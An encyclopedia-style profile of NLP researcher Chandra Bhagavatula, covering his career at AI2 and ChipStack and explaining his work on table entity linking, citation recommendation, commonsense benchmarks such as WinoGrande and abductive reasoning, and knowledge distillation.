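# Chandra Bhagavatula: career and research

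## Who is Chandra Bhagavatula, and where has he worked?

Chandra Bhagavatula is a computer scientist in natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. He did most of his published research at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit in Seattle, which he joined in 2016 after a PhD at Northwestern University. His early projects there helped people search scientific papers. He later turned to commonsense reasoning, the inferences about people, objects and events that most people make without being told. He was third of ten authors on the 2021 paper that introduced Delphi, an experiment in machine moral judgement.

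By March 2025 he had moved to industry. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025), on which he is eighth of nine authors, lists his affiliation as ChipStack AI, a startup whose software helps engineers check chip designs. This is his latest documented position. Cadence Design Systems, a large maker of chip-design software, agreed to buy ChipStack in November 2025, but whether he moved to Cadence is unconfirmed.

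The dates below come from the CV that Bhagavatula has put online, except for the last row, which rests on the 2025 paper.

| Dates | Position | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2004 – Jul 2008 | BTech in computer science, National Institute of Technology | Allahabad, India |
| Jul 2008 – Jul 2010 | Senior software engineer, Yahoo! | Bengaluru, India |
| Sep 2010 – May 2016 | PhD in computer science, Northwestern University | Evanston, Illinois |
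| Jun – Sep 2011 | Software development intern, Amazon | Seattle |
| Jun – Sep 2013 | Research intern, Oracle | Burlington, Massachusetts |
| Jun – Sep 2015 | Research intern, AI2 | Seattle |
| Jun 2016 – Jun 2019 | Research scientist, AI2 | Seattle |
| Jul 2019 – Dec 2022 | Senior research scientist, AI2 | Seattle |
| Jan – Mar 2023 | Affiliate assistant professor, University of Washington | Seattle |
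| Jan 2023 – end date unknown | Lead research scientist, AI2 | Seattle |
| By Mar 2025 | ChipStack AI, title unknown | |

### From software engineering to research

Bhagavatula worked as a programmer for two years before graduate school. His first internship, at Amazon, was also a software job, and his next two were in research. The last was at AI2 in the summer of 2015, and he returned there as a full-time research scientist in June 2016, the month after his PhD ended.

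His doctoral work was mostly about extracting structured knowledge from Wikipedia's text and tables. Some of the papers from it list him as Chandra Sekhar Bhagavatula. His page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, has seven entries for 2013 to 2015, all co-authored with the Northwestern computer scientist Doug Downey. Downey later went to AI2 as well. On his personal Northwestern page, he writes about being away from the university to direct the research group behind Semantic Scholar, AI2's search engine for scientific papers. The two kept publishing together at AI2 in Seattle.

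### The AI2 years

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up AI2 in 2014. It publishes research, much as a university department does, but also builds and runs public services such as Semantic Scholar. Bhagavatula's first post there, from 2016 to 2019, was largely on Semantic Scholar. Bhagavatula lists three projects from that work. Citeomatic recommends papers to cite. The second project was software that picks out the claims in research documents. The third was entity linking, which means matching a phrase in a text or table to the thing it names in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia.

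Much of this work depends on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or documents, so that similar items have similar numbers. A program that has an embedding for every paper in a collection can compute one for a new manuscript and look for the papers whose embeddings are closest. This lets it find relevant papers even when they share few words with the manuscript.

Bhagavatula turned to commonsense reasoning before he was promoted to senior research scientist in July 2019. In 2018 he was fourth of nine authors on ATOMIC, a collection of everyday if-then knowledge and the first paper dblp lists that he wrote with Yejin Choi. Choi, a professor at the University of Washington, also ran Mosaic, the AI2 team that worked on commonsense reasoning. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' profile, *Yejin Choi*, gives Choi's AI2 title as senior research manager. Choi is a co-author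 on nearly everything Bhagavatula has published since 2019.

For that second post, he lists datasets and models for abductive reasoning (inferring the most plausible explanation of an observation) and counterfactual reasoning (working out how things would have gone if some fact had been different). He also lists methods for automatically filling gaps in a knowledge base.

A language model is a program trained to predict text, which can then write, classify or answer questions. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare systems. In a typical project of the period, a team collected several thousand questions that people find easy, fine-tuned a language model on most of them, and then tested it on questions it had not seen. If people scored far above the model, the team had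 found something the model could not yet do. It was hard to write questions that a model could not answer by a shortcut, such as a word that appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones. A Mosaic paper on that problem won an Outstanding Paper Award at the AAAI conference in 2020, and Bhagavatula was the third of its four authors.

*Chandra Bhagavatula*, a speaker biography from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for one of its events, dates from these years. It gives the senior title and lists commonsense reasoning and language generation as his main interests, along with a broader interest in combining common sense with computer vision.

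In January 2023 he became a lead research scientist, and by then his interests had shifted again. Bhagavatula puts the efficiency of large language models first on his current list, followed by the limits of the transformer, the neural-network design that nearly all of them use. Commonsense reasoning is no longer on it. The projects he gives for the new post are of two kinds:

- Knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The aim was to get good results from models cheap enough to run widely.
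- The later stages of training a chatbot. In instruction tuning, developers fine-tune a language model on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. Bhagavatula wanted to know what these two stages change inside the model.

The second project is relevant to alignment, the problem of making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend and within acceptable norms, because developers do much of that work during those two stages.

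He began teaching the same month, as an affiliate assistant professor at the University of Washington. He gave an advanced graduate course in natural language processing for the computer science department's professional master's programme. The appointment lasted three months, or one academic quarter. He may also have taught in India, at the Jio Institute. The university's profile page, *Dr. Chandra Sekhar Bhagavatula*, lists him as adjunct faculty for advanced natural language processing, but his CV doesn't mention the post.

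### When he left AI2

The Jio Institute page still lists him as a senior research scientist at AI2, and dblp still lists AI2 as his affiliation. Both conflict with the 2025 paper and look out of date. By January 2023 he no longer held the senior title, and bibliographies tend to keep an old affiliation until someone corrects it.

Bhagavatula left at some point between late 2023 and March 2025. His CV still lists the lead post as "present", and its newest entry is a paper from a December 2023 conference. Conferences accept papers some months ahead, so the CV could date from that autumn.

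His publications point to the earlier part of that range. dblp lists eight preprints (papers posted online before a journal or conference publishes them) for 2023 and none for 2024. Four conference papers appeared in 2024, but all had been preprints the year before. The only other item for 2024 is a journal article on how language models handle generalisations such as "birds fly", with Bhagavatula second of five authors. This gap is consistent with him stopping full-time research around the start of 2024, although researchers can also publish little in a year without changing jobs.

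Choi also left AI2, and has announced a post as a senior director at NVIDIA and a professorship at Stanford from 2025. Neither Bhagavatula nor Choi lists AI2 as an affiliation on the March 2025 paper, which tests whether a commercial language model has memorised a given text.

### ChipStack and Cadence

According to GeekWire, ChipStack emerged in 2023 from the AI2 Incubator, a startup programme that began at AI2, and raised more than $7 million. Its founders had hardware backgrounds. Kartik Hegde, the chief executive, had finished a PhD at the University of Illinois in 2022, and Hamid Shojaei, the chief technology officer, had worked at Google, Qualcomm and the chip startup Lightmatter. GeekWire calls ChipStack a Seattle company, while Built In's *ChipStack*, a profile on a jobs site, puts the headquarters in Campbell, California. The company may have had people in both places, since it advertised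 jobs in Seattle.

The company's product deals with chip verification. Engineers describe a chip's logic in code, and they have to make sure the code matches the specification before a factory makes the chip, because a mistake in finished silicon is very expensive to fix. They first write a test plan, which lists the behaviours to check, and then a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated chip and compares the outputs with the correct ones. When a test fails, someone has to find the fault. This is slow, and for a complex chip it can take longer than the design itself.

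In ChipStack's software, AI agents do much of the work. These are programs that carry out a task in several steps and run other software as they go. Built In's profile describes five agents. They first build a model of what the designer intended, then guide the engineer through a test plan and generate the testbench. Later steps include help with debugging.

Bhagavatula's expertise in language models is relevant at a chip company, since agents of this kind run on them. ChipStack advertised on Built In Vancouver for a senior engineer in Seattle to build language models into chip-design software, and the advert listed AI2 among the places where the company's team had worked. Neither the advert nor the 2025 paper gives Bhagavatula's title or the part of the product he worked on.

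Cadence (2025) announced its purchase of ChipStack on 10 November for an undisclosed price, after the two companies had connected their products for several years. It welcomed "the entire ChipStack team", which GeekWire put at 20 people. Neither account names Bhagavatula. He was presumably one of the 20 if he was still at ChipStack that month, but the only evidence that he worked there dates from eight months before the deal, so his move to Cadence is unconfirmed.

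Cadence kept the ChipStack name for the product. On 10 February 2026 it launched the ChipStack AI Super Agent, which writes and checks design code and can run on OpenAI's GPT models or NVIDIA's open Nemotron models. Bloomberg's *Cadence Touts AI as Way to Speed Design, Cope With Labor Crunch* (2026) described it more modestly as an assistant to engineers. Cadence advertises productivity gains of up to ten times. The most specific figure is from the chip company Tenstorrent, a customer that tried the software for three months on three blocks of a design and cut verification time by up to four times. Both figures are best cases from the seller's press release. Cadence (2026) has since made the agent generally available to customers. The launch announcement does not name Bhagavatula either.

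## What did Bhagavatula work on at Northwestern and Semantic Scholar?

Between 2013 and 2018, Bhagavatula worked mostly on turning documents written for people, first Web pages and then scientific papers, into data that programs can search.

Bhagavatula's dissertation title and adviser are unconfirmed, and his CV lists neither. His adviser was probably Doug Downey, his co-author throughout the doctorate.

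### Tables on Wikipedia

A program can get facts from tables more easily than from prose, where it has to find the facts and then put them together. In a table of countries and their GDP, for example, each row gives one fact in the same form. *Methods for Exploring and Mining Tables on Wikipedia* (2013) introduced WikiTables, a system that extracted 1.4 million tables from Wikipedia and let users search and combine them. Bhagavatula was the first author and wrote the paper with Thanapon Noraset, a colleague at Northwestern, and Downey.

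The main task was to find useful columns to add to a table. Given a table of GDP by country, for example, WikiTables looked for other tables with a matching list of countries and might add a column for population. When two raters judged the added columns on 20 random Wikipedia pages, WikiTables reached 62% accuracy, compared with 29% for a simpler method that ranked columns by how many values the two tables shared. Accuracy fell to 43% without semantic relatedness, a measure that treats two Wikipedia pages as related if many of the same pages link to both.

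WikiTables also did well at finding tables by keyword. On 100 test queries, it returned 63 relevant results, against 40 for an earlier table-search system and 35 for Google's web search. It was much worse at identifying which pairs of columns had an interesting correlation. It was right 71% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 66% of the time. Northwestern University's project page offers the extracted data and the hand-labelled sets for download.

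### TabEL: working out what a table cell refers to

WikiTables relied on links that Wikipedia's editors had already put in tables, but many cells have none, and adding them is a case of entity linking. The group had already built an entity linker for ordinary text. *WebSAIL Wikifier* (Noraset, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2013) reports that this linker scored 58.1% in that year's TAC evaluation, a shared test for such systems. Tables need a different approach because a cell often holds only a name, with no surrounding sentence to show which meaning is right.

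Bhagavatula, Noraset and Downey (2015), in *TabEL*, used the rest of the table instead. Bhagavatula was again first author, and AI2 paid for part of the work. TabEL matches cells to YAGO, a knowledge base of more than 2.8 million entities that correspond to Wikipedia pages. It works in three steps:

1. **Find the phrases.** In each cell, TabEL takes the longest phrase that people have used as the text of a link to Wikipedia. If the cell has more text, it carries on from there, so "Barack Obama & Mitt Romney" gives two phrases.
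2. **List the candidates.** Every entity that the phrase has ever linked to becomes a candidate. "Chicago" is the text of 16,884 links within Wikipedia, which lead to 289 different pages, including the city, a band and a film. The city is much the likeliest, with a probability of 0.80.
3. **Choose between them.** A trained model ranks the candidates. It considers how often the phrase has meant each one, how closely each is related to the entities in the same row and column, and whether each usually appears in tables with similar contents.

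The third step is circular because the best choice for one cell depends on the choices for its neighbours, which are also uncertain. TabEL assigns an initial choice to every cell, then repeatedly recalculates the scores and updates the choices until no cell changes or it reaches a set number of passes.

The paper's own example is a list of tall buildings:

| Building | City | State |
|---|---|---|
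| Willis Tower | Chicago | Illinois |
| One WTC | New York | New York |
| MetLife Tower | New York | New York |

Suppose the first pass matches every "New York" to the city, and gets Chicago and Illinois right. On the second pass, New York City still fits the middle column, because it often appears in tables alongside Chicago. It fits the last column less well, because that column includes Illinois, which tends to share a column with New York State in other tables. The state now scores higher, so TabEL changes those two cells to the state. A third pass changes nothing, and the program stops.

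The main rival was a 2010 system by Limaye and colleagues, which tried to work out each column's type while linking its entities, and preferred entities of the same type. This relies on the knowledge base having the right types. When Bhagavatula and his co-authors checked Wikipedia's tables against DBpedia, another knowledge base, only 24.3% of columns had a most specific type that all their entities shared. TabEL doesn't need a shared type, since it only favours entities that tend to occur together.

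The table below shows the percentage of phrases that each method linked correctly. The "most common meaning" method always picks the entity that a phrase most often links to, without using the rest of the table where the phrase appears.

| Test set | Phrases | Limaye and colleagues | Commonest meaning | TabEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web tables, original labels | 9,036 | 81.37 | 84.41 | 89.41 |
| Web tables, corrected labels | 9,036 | – | 87.56 | 92.94 |
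| Wikipedia tables with many links | Over 140,000 | 84.28 | 91.27 | 97.16 |
| Random Wikipedia tables | About 50,000 | – | 87.83 | 96.17 |

TabEL was clearly better than the older system, but so was simply choosing the most common meaning. On the Wikipedia tables with many links, simple link counts account for 7 of the 13 points TabEL gained, and looking at the rest of the table accounts for the other 6.

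The abstract also overstates one result. It reports a 60% cut in errors on Web tables, but the cut is 43% on the original labels. The higher figure fits only a comparison of TabEL's score on the corrected labels with the older system's score on the uncorrected ones. TabEL was also slow on Wikipedia tables with many links, taking about 32 seconds for each. *Web Table Extraction, Retrieval and Augmentation* (2020), a survey, lists the work among the key references.

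### Borrowing context from a language model

Before a program can link a name in scientific text, it has to find the name without the cell borders that a table provides. The usual approach is sequence tagging, which labels each word as part of a name or not. The right label can depend on context. For example, "Central" is part of an organisation's name in "A Central Bank spokesman" and part of a place name in "The Central African Republic". Taggers of the time learned about context only from hand-labelled text, which was scarce.

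*Semi-supervised sequence tagging with bidirectional language models* (2017) presented a way to use unlabelled text as well. Bhagavatula was the third author, after Matthew Peters and Waleed Ammar and before Russell Power. All four were at AI2.

Their method uses two language models, both pre-trained on about 800 million words of news. One predicts each word from the words before it, and the other from the words after it. To make a prediction, each model turns the words it has processed so far into an embedding of the current word in its context. The team joined the two embeddings for each word and fed them into the tagger between its first and second layers. They then trained the tagger on labelled text without changing the language models.

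The main test was named-entity recognition, or finding the names of people, places and organisations. The measure was F1, which combines precision (how many of the program's answers are right) with recall (how many of the right answers it finds). The extra embeddings raised F1 from 90.87 to 91.93 on a standard set of Reuters news stories. The previous best was 91.62, from a system that also used ready-made lists of names. The gain was larger when labelled text was scarce. With 1% of the training data, F1 rose from 67.66 to 71.01.

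Peters and colleagues also found that language models trained only on the small labelled dataset gave no improvement, so the large body of extra text was essential. For Semantic Scholar, the most useful result was that the method also worked on other subjects. Language models trained only on news raised F1 on scientific papers from 49.93 to 54.05. The tagger was a major part of AI2's winning entry in one track of a 2017 contest on extracting information from papers.

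Peters later led the work on ELMo, a 2018 system that developed the same idea, but Bhagavatula was not one of its authors. The 2017 tagger used only the top layer of each language model, whereas ELMo combined all the layers. ELMo improved results on six language tasks and helped make pre-trained language models standard in the field.

### The literature graph

*Construction of the Literature Graph in Semantic Scholar* (Ammar, Groeneveld and colleagues, 2018) describes the database behind Semantic Scholar, which drew on both lines of work. Bhagavatula was third of the paper's 23 authors, who also included Downey. The graph had more than 280 million nodes: 37 million papers, 12 million authors, 400,000 scientific concepts and 237 million mentions of concepts in papers. Its links connected papers to their authors and to the papers they cited, and mentions to the concepts they referred to. A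 tagger using the 2017 language-model embeddings found phrases that mentioned concepts. An entity linker then used an index similar to TabEL's to choose a meaning for each phrase, since "ILP" in a computer science paper could mean inductive logic programming or integer linear programming. In biomedical papers the linker scored 85.8, compared with 54.2 for always picking the most common meaning. In computer science it scored 84.6, barely above the 84.2 for the same baseline. Some concepts also appeared twice, under different identifiers in different knowledge bases. Bhagavatula was second of six authors on a separate 2018 paper about matching such duplicates in biomedicine.

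### Citeomatic: recommending papers to cite

Bhagavatula's main paper from this period is about finding references for an unfinished manuscript. He was the first author, and his co-authors were Sergey Feldman, Russell Power and Waleed Ammar.

*Content-Based Citation Recommendation* (Bhagavatula, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) presents Citeomatic, a system that can recommend citations for a manuscript from just its title and abstract. Most earlier systems also needed the authors' names, the journal or conference the manuscript was meant for, or some of its references. That information may be missing from an early draft, and peer review often hides the authors' names.

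Comparing a draft closely with millions of papers would take too long, so Citeomatic first makes a rough selection and then examines it more carefully.

**Selecting candidates.** Citeomatic gives every paper an embedding. Each word has its own list of numbers and a weight for how much it matters. The program adds up the weighted lists for the title, does the same for the abstract, and takes a weighted average of the two. It learns these numbers from groups of three papers: a paper q, a paper d⁺ that q cites, and a paper d⁻ that it doesn't. Training tries to reduce this quantity:

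loss = max(0, α + s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺))

Here s is the similarity of two embeddings and α is a margin. If α is 0.1 and the cited paper has a similarity of 0.7, an uncited paper at 0.65 gives a loss of 0.05, and training widens the gap between the two similarities. An uncited paper at 0.4 gives no loss because the gap is already larger than α.

Random papers that q didn't cite are usually about something else and too easy to reject. The team therefore added uncited papers whose embeddings were similar to q's, as well as papers cited by q's references. Leaving out the papers with similar embeddings noticeably lowered the final scores.

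For a new draft, the program takes the nearest papers and adds everything those papers cite. Using the five nearest papers worked best on the largest dataset, and the search took 144 milliseconds. With 50, the search took more than twice as long and the results were worse.

A second neural network then reranks the candidates by estimating, for each one, the probability that the draft should cite it. Its inputs include the similarity of the titles and abstracts, the words they share and the number of times other papers have cited the candidate. It can also use authors, venue and key phrases if available. Shared words were among the most useful inputs. The team tried more elaborate networks for reading the text, but these were much slower and no more accurate.

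Citeomatic needs only a paper's text, so it can add a new paper to its collection on the day the paper appears, without retraining. Some earlier methods could recommend a paper only after someone had cited it.

The team tested Citeomatic on two existing datasets, DBLP (over 50,000 computer science papers) and PubMed (over 45,000 medical papers). They also released OpenCorpus, a dataset of 6.9 million papers, and tested on papers from later years than those in the training set. F1@20 is the F1 score for the top 20 recommendations, counting a recommendation as correct if the real paper cites it. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages a score that is 1 if the first correct recommendation is at the top of the list, 0.5 if it is second, and so on. Each cell below gives F1@20 and then MRR.

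| Method | DBLP | PubMed | OpenCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, a standard keyword search | 0.119 / 0.425 | 0.209 / 0.574 | 0.058 / 0.218 |
| ClusCite, the previous best | 0.237 / 0.548 | 0.274 / 0.578 | – |
| Citeomatic, selection only | 0.282 / 0.579 | 0.309 / 0.699 | 0.109 / 0.221 |
| With reranking | 0.302 / 0.672 | 0.325 / 0.754 | 0.126 / 0.330 |
| With reranking and metadata | 0.303 / 0.689 | 0.329 / 0.771 | 0.125 / 0.330 |

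Citeomatic beat ClusCite without using authors or venues, which ClusCite used. The team could not train ClusCite on OpenCorpus because the dataset was too large for it.

The scores on OpenCorpus look low partly because of how the test works. Papers there have 8.4 references on average, so most of a list of 20 recommendations would count as wrong even if it included every reference. A relevant recommendation also counts as wrong if the paper didn't cite it.

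**Metadata and self-citation.** Adding authors, venue and key phrases raised the scores slightly on the two small datasets but made no real difference on OpenCorpus, although the team wrote in the results caption that metadata gave the best results on every dataset. The team suspected that a model with access to author names would favour the authors' own earlier work. They compared where the reranker placed papers that shared an author with the draft, with and without metadata. The version with metadata consistently placed them nearer the top.

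Researchers often cite themselves, so a test based on real reference lists rewards a tool for suggesting an author's own papers. But authors already know those papers, so the score overstates how useful the tool is. This is a good reason to leave authors' names out, even where they raise the score slightly.

Boudin (2021), in *ACM-CR*, called the existing test sets for citation recommendation noisy and unreliable because programs had built them by extracting references from PDFs. He began building a hand-checked set. His criticism probably applies to OpenCorpus too, since Semantic Scholar often extracted references the same way.

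### How the field has changed since

These systems are now several generations old. Searching by embedding and then reranking is still a common design, but transformer language models now usually do both jobs, whereas Citeomatic added up separate numbers for each word. Semantic Scholar has also grown. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes a graph of more than 200 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links, with embeddings included. Downey co-wrote that paper, but Bhagavatula did not.

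Newer tools can also find relevant documents and use a language model to write an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Open-Source Agentic Hybrid RAG Framework for Scientific Literature Review* (2025) applies this method to literature reviews, with an AI agent handling the retrieval.

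## What did the commonsense research with Yejin Choi find?

Bhagavatula and Choi published together from 2018, mostly on whether language models could make everyday inferences. In 2019 they and their co-authors found that the best models did far worse than people when the wording of test questions didn't give away the answers. Two years later they trained a small model on a much larger model's output, and the small model wrote better commonsense inferences than the larger one. A 2023 paper looked at why models failed at long multiplication.

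### The move to Mosaic

Bhagavatula probably joined Mosaic in 2018 or 2019. No source gives the date, but his papers moved from Citeomatic to ATOMIC during 2018. AI2's *WinoGrande* project page, on Mosaic's website, lists him as an author of a 2019 preprint, and AI2 (2020) described him and his coauthors as Mosaic researchers in a February 2020 newsletter.

Each entry in ATOMIC has an event, a relation and an inference. For example, the 2020 edition, which Bhagavatula also co-wrote, links the event "X attacks Y" to the inference "X is restrained" through the relation "hindered by". Other relations cover what X wanted, what X needed beforehand and how X feels afterwards. People wrote the entries, and Choi and others then trained a language model called COMET on them to produce inferences about events outside the collection. Delphi later drew on the team's commonsense models.

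### Choosing the best explanation

*Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first large test of abductive reasoning in everyday stories. Bhagavatula was the first of nine authors, and the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020.

Each question gives the beginning and end of a story and two explanations of what happened in between. In one example, Carl goes to a store, desperate to find flour tortillas for a recipe, and leaves very frustrated. Either the cashier was rude, or the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones. The second explanation is better because it connects Carl's frustration with what he came for.

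The team wrote this as a probability. If O₁ is the beginning, O₂ the end and h an explanation, then

P(h | O₁, O₂) ∝ P(O₂ | h, O₁) × P(h | O₁)

The last term is how likely the explanation is, given the beginning. The term before it is how likely the end is, given both the beginning and the explanation. A simpler model, which the team called a linear chain, leaves the beginning (O₁) out of that term and so treats Carl like any shopper who left a store frustrated. Rude cashiers frustrate more shoppers than missing tortillas do, so the simpler model can choose the wrong explanation here.

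The stories, each five sentences long, came from an existing collection. Crowd workers read the beginning and end and wrote what might have happened in between. Other workers then changed up to five words of a good explanation to make it implausible. This produced about 20,000 stories with more than 200,000 explanations. The team then used a step they call adversarial filtering to keep, for each story, a pair of explanations that Google's language model BERT could not easily distinguish.

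Before filtering, BERT got more than 88% of the questions right. The table shows its accuracy after filtering, when the team fine-tuned it on different parts of each question.

| What BERT could use | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The two explanations only | 59.5 |
| Explanations and the beginning | 63.5 |
| Explanations and the end | 66.6 |
| Everything, linear chain | 68.9 |
| Everything, full model | 68.6 |
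| People (majority of three) | 91.4 |

BERT gained only about two points from seeing the beginning as well as the end. The full model, which a case like Carl's calls for, did no better than the linear chain. (The paper's text credits the 68.9% to the full model, but its results table gives that score to the linear chain.)

Part of the gap between BERT and people comes from the filtering, since the team picked questions that were hard for BERT. But the score of GPT, an early OpenAI model that wasn't used to choose them, also fell, from 80% to 63.1%. The remaining questions were therefore harder for models in general, and people still found them easy.

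Writing an explanation was harder than choosing one. Judges accepted 96% of the explanations people wrote, but only 45% of those from the best model, a version of GPT-2 with COMET's inferences added as embeddings. GPT-2 without COMET scored 42%, so the knowledge in ATOMIC helped only a little. Adding the same inferences as text lowered the score to 38%.

The most recent scores on this test come from *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), which tested four small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They scored between 65% and 74% without any training on these questions, and between 72% and 80% after further training on other abductive tasks. That training rewarded a model for a correct answer, for accounting for more of the observed details, and for reasoning from the evidence to the explanation instead of the other way round. Humans score 91.4%, and the leading models,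 which are much larger, would probably do better than these.

### WinoGrande and its award

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a set of 273 pronoun puzzles that experts wrote to be easy for people and hard for machines. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. By 2019, language models scored about 90% on a version of this test.

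In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues suspected that the models were using shortcuts. Bhagavatula was the third of four authors. In one puzzle from a similar test, lions ate zebras because "they" are predators. A model can correctly match "they" to the lions just because "predators" often appears near "lions". An earlier study had found word associations like this in 13.5% of the Winograd puzzles.

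The team paid crowd workers 40 cents for each pair of new puzzles. To keep the subjects varied, the workers had to use a word from a randomly chosen how-to article. Three other workers checked each question, and about 53,000 of the 77,000 passed. The team then ran AfLite, a cheaper form of adversarial filtering:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of the questions, then discard those questions.
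2. Use this model to compute an embedding for each of the other 47,000.
3. Train 64 very simple classifiers, each on a different random set of 10,000 embeddings, and use each one to predict the answers to the remaining questions.
4. Give each question a score, which is the share of these predictions that were right. Remove up to 500 questions with the highest scores, provided the score is at least 75%.
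5. Repeat until fewer than 500 questions qualify.

If such a simple classifier can find the answer from an embedding, the question probably contains a statistical giveaway. AfLite removed a question about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting. The positive word goes with the thing the monkey liked, a pattern shared by many other questions, though no single word gives the answer away. AfLite kept a question in which Robert woke at nine, Samuel woke at six, and "he" had less time to get ready for school. Answering it requires comparing the two times.

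AfLite left 12,282 questions, including 1,767 for the final test. People got 94.0% of the test right. RoBERTa got 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions and about 59% after training on 800. In the fairest comparison with the older challenge, a single version of RoBERTa that the team had trained on another set of pronoun puzzles scored 83.1% on the Winograd puzzles and 58.9% on WinoGrande.

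AfLite apparently removed most of the questions that RoBERTa could learn from, along with the giveaways. The 41,000 training questions included about 31,000 that AfLite had rejected. RoBERTa did no better than guessing when the team trained it on only the 9,248 training questions that passed the filter, but it scored 74.7% when trained on a random set of about 10,000 from the full collection.

WinoGrande won the AAAI award in 2020. The presentation took place in New York on 11 February (AIhub, *Congratulations to the #AAAI20 outstanding paper award winners*, 2020). In a 2020 announcement by the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, Choi said the results suggested that "common sense is not yet common" in machine understanding. Bhagavatula was also third of seven authors on a follow-up paper about AfLite that year.

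A high score on WinoGrande turned out to be weak evidence of common sense too. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) objects that many of WinoGrande's sentences don't meet the original rules for such puzzles. It adds that the UNICORN system had reached 91.2% "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". UNICORN came from the same group as WinoGrande, and Bhagavatula was third of its four authors.

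The best models now do as well as people on this test. In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) tested several models on the English questions, with three worked examples in the prompt.

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa (2019) | 79.1 |
| UNICORN (2021) | 91.2 |
| GPT-5, thinking off (2025) | 83.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal thinking (2025) | 89.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 94.7 |
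| People | 94.0 |

RoBERTa and UNICORN were trained on WinoGrande questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the three 2025 models. Newer models have since replaced those three, but the test can measure little further improvement. While translating the test, Ojastu and colleagues found that 89 of its 1,767 questions (5%) were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

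Some models may also depend on how the questions are worded. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rewrote the questions from a separate WinoGrande set so that the blank came at the end of the sentence. All the models they tested did worse, with the largest Llama 2 model falling from 78% to 70%. Memorisation of the questions explained little of the drop, but the team also had to change how it calculated a model's choice, which could account for some of it. The models were older open ones, so the result may not hold for a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

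### Training a small model on a large one's output

Paying people to write commonsense knowledge is expensive, so in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), West, Bhagavatula and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3 write a new version of ATOMIC instead. Bhagavatula was the second of nine authors, and the paper appeared at the NAACL conference in 2022.

In ordinary knowledge distillation, the smaller model learns to match the larger one's probabilities. Here it learned from text that the larger model had written. People could read and check the text, and the team could transfer only the commonsense knowledge it wanted. The process had four steps:

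1. **Write events.** The team showed GPT-3 ten events at a time from a list of 100 good ones, and it continued the list. This produced 165,000 events, compared with 6,200 in the human-written version.
2. **Write inferences.** For each event and each of seven relations, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-3 wrote ten inferences. Given "X goes jogging" and the words "For this to happen, X needed to", it might add "wear running shoes". After the team removed duplicates and fragments, 6.46 million entries remained.
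3. **Filter them.** People judged whether a sample of entries was correct. The team trained a second model, the critic, on their judgements and used it to discard entries that were probably wrong.
4. **Train the student.** The team fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model about a hundredth the size of GPT-3, on the entries that were left.

In mathematical terms, the critic turns GPT-3 into a better teacher:

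P(x) ∝ P_GPT-3(x) × A(x)

A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts entry x and 0 if it doesn't. Rejected entries therefore never reach the student, and accepted entries keep their relative probabilities.

The student was more accurate at commonsense inference than both GPT-3 and an equivalent model trained on the human-written entries. It did better than GPT-3 even without the critic, which the team had not expected. Stricter filtering improved the student further, although it left fewer examples to learn from.

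The new collection cost about $6,000 to generate. By the team's estimate, the 609,000 human-written entries for the same relations had cost about $40,000.

West and colleagues also say their collection is more diverse than the human one. It has more distinct entries in total, but they make up a smaller share of the collection. By their measure of overlap, about 4.4 million of the 6.5 million machine-written entries, or two-thirds, were clearly different from one another, compared with more than 90% of the human-written entries. The least varied relation was how X feels after an event, where about a million machine-written entries contained only some 2,000 different answers. The human version had about 12,000 different answers in 62,000 entries.

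Bhagavatula was the first of nine authors on the next step, *I2D2*, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2023. Bhagavatula describes it as a way for small language models to compete with models 100 times their size. Its full title names two techniques, NeuroLogic and self-imitation. NeuroLogic, which came from the same group, makes a model's text obey logical rules, such as which words it must contain. In self-imitation, a model learns from its own output.

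Distillation through text is now a common way to build small models. Salimi and colleagues tested four small models in 2026, including a 7-billion-parameter one that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training an existing model on text from its much larger model, R1.

### Why models failed at multiplication

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) turned from common sense to problems that need many exact steps. They tested long multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about picking numbers from a list. Bhagavatula was eighth of 16 authors. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew longer.

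The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications to check whether the models had just seen too few examples. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. It still failed on them when it was trained on the written working as well as the answers. Much longer training didn't help either, and cost $50,000 with answers only and $40,000 with working.

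The team's explanation is that the models matched patterns from training instead of learning a general method. To test this, they broke each multiplication into a graph of small steps. For 7 × 49, the steps are 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6, then 7 × 4 = 28, add 6 to get 34, and join the digits to get 343. GPT-3's training data had contained the necessary chains of steps much more often for new problems it got right than for those it got wrong.

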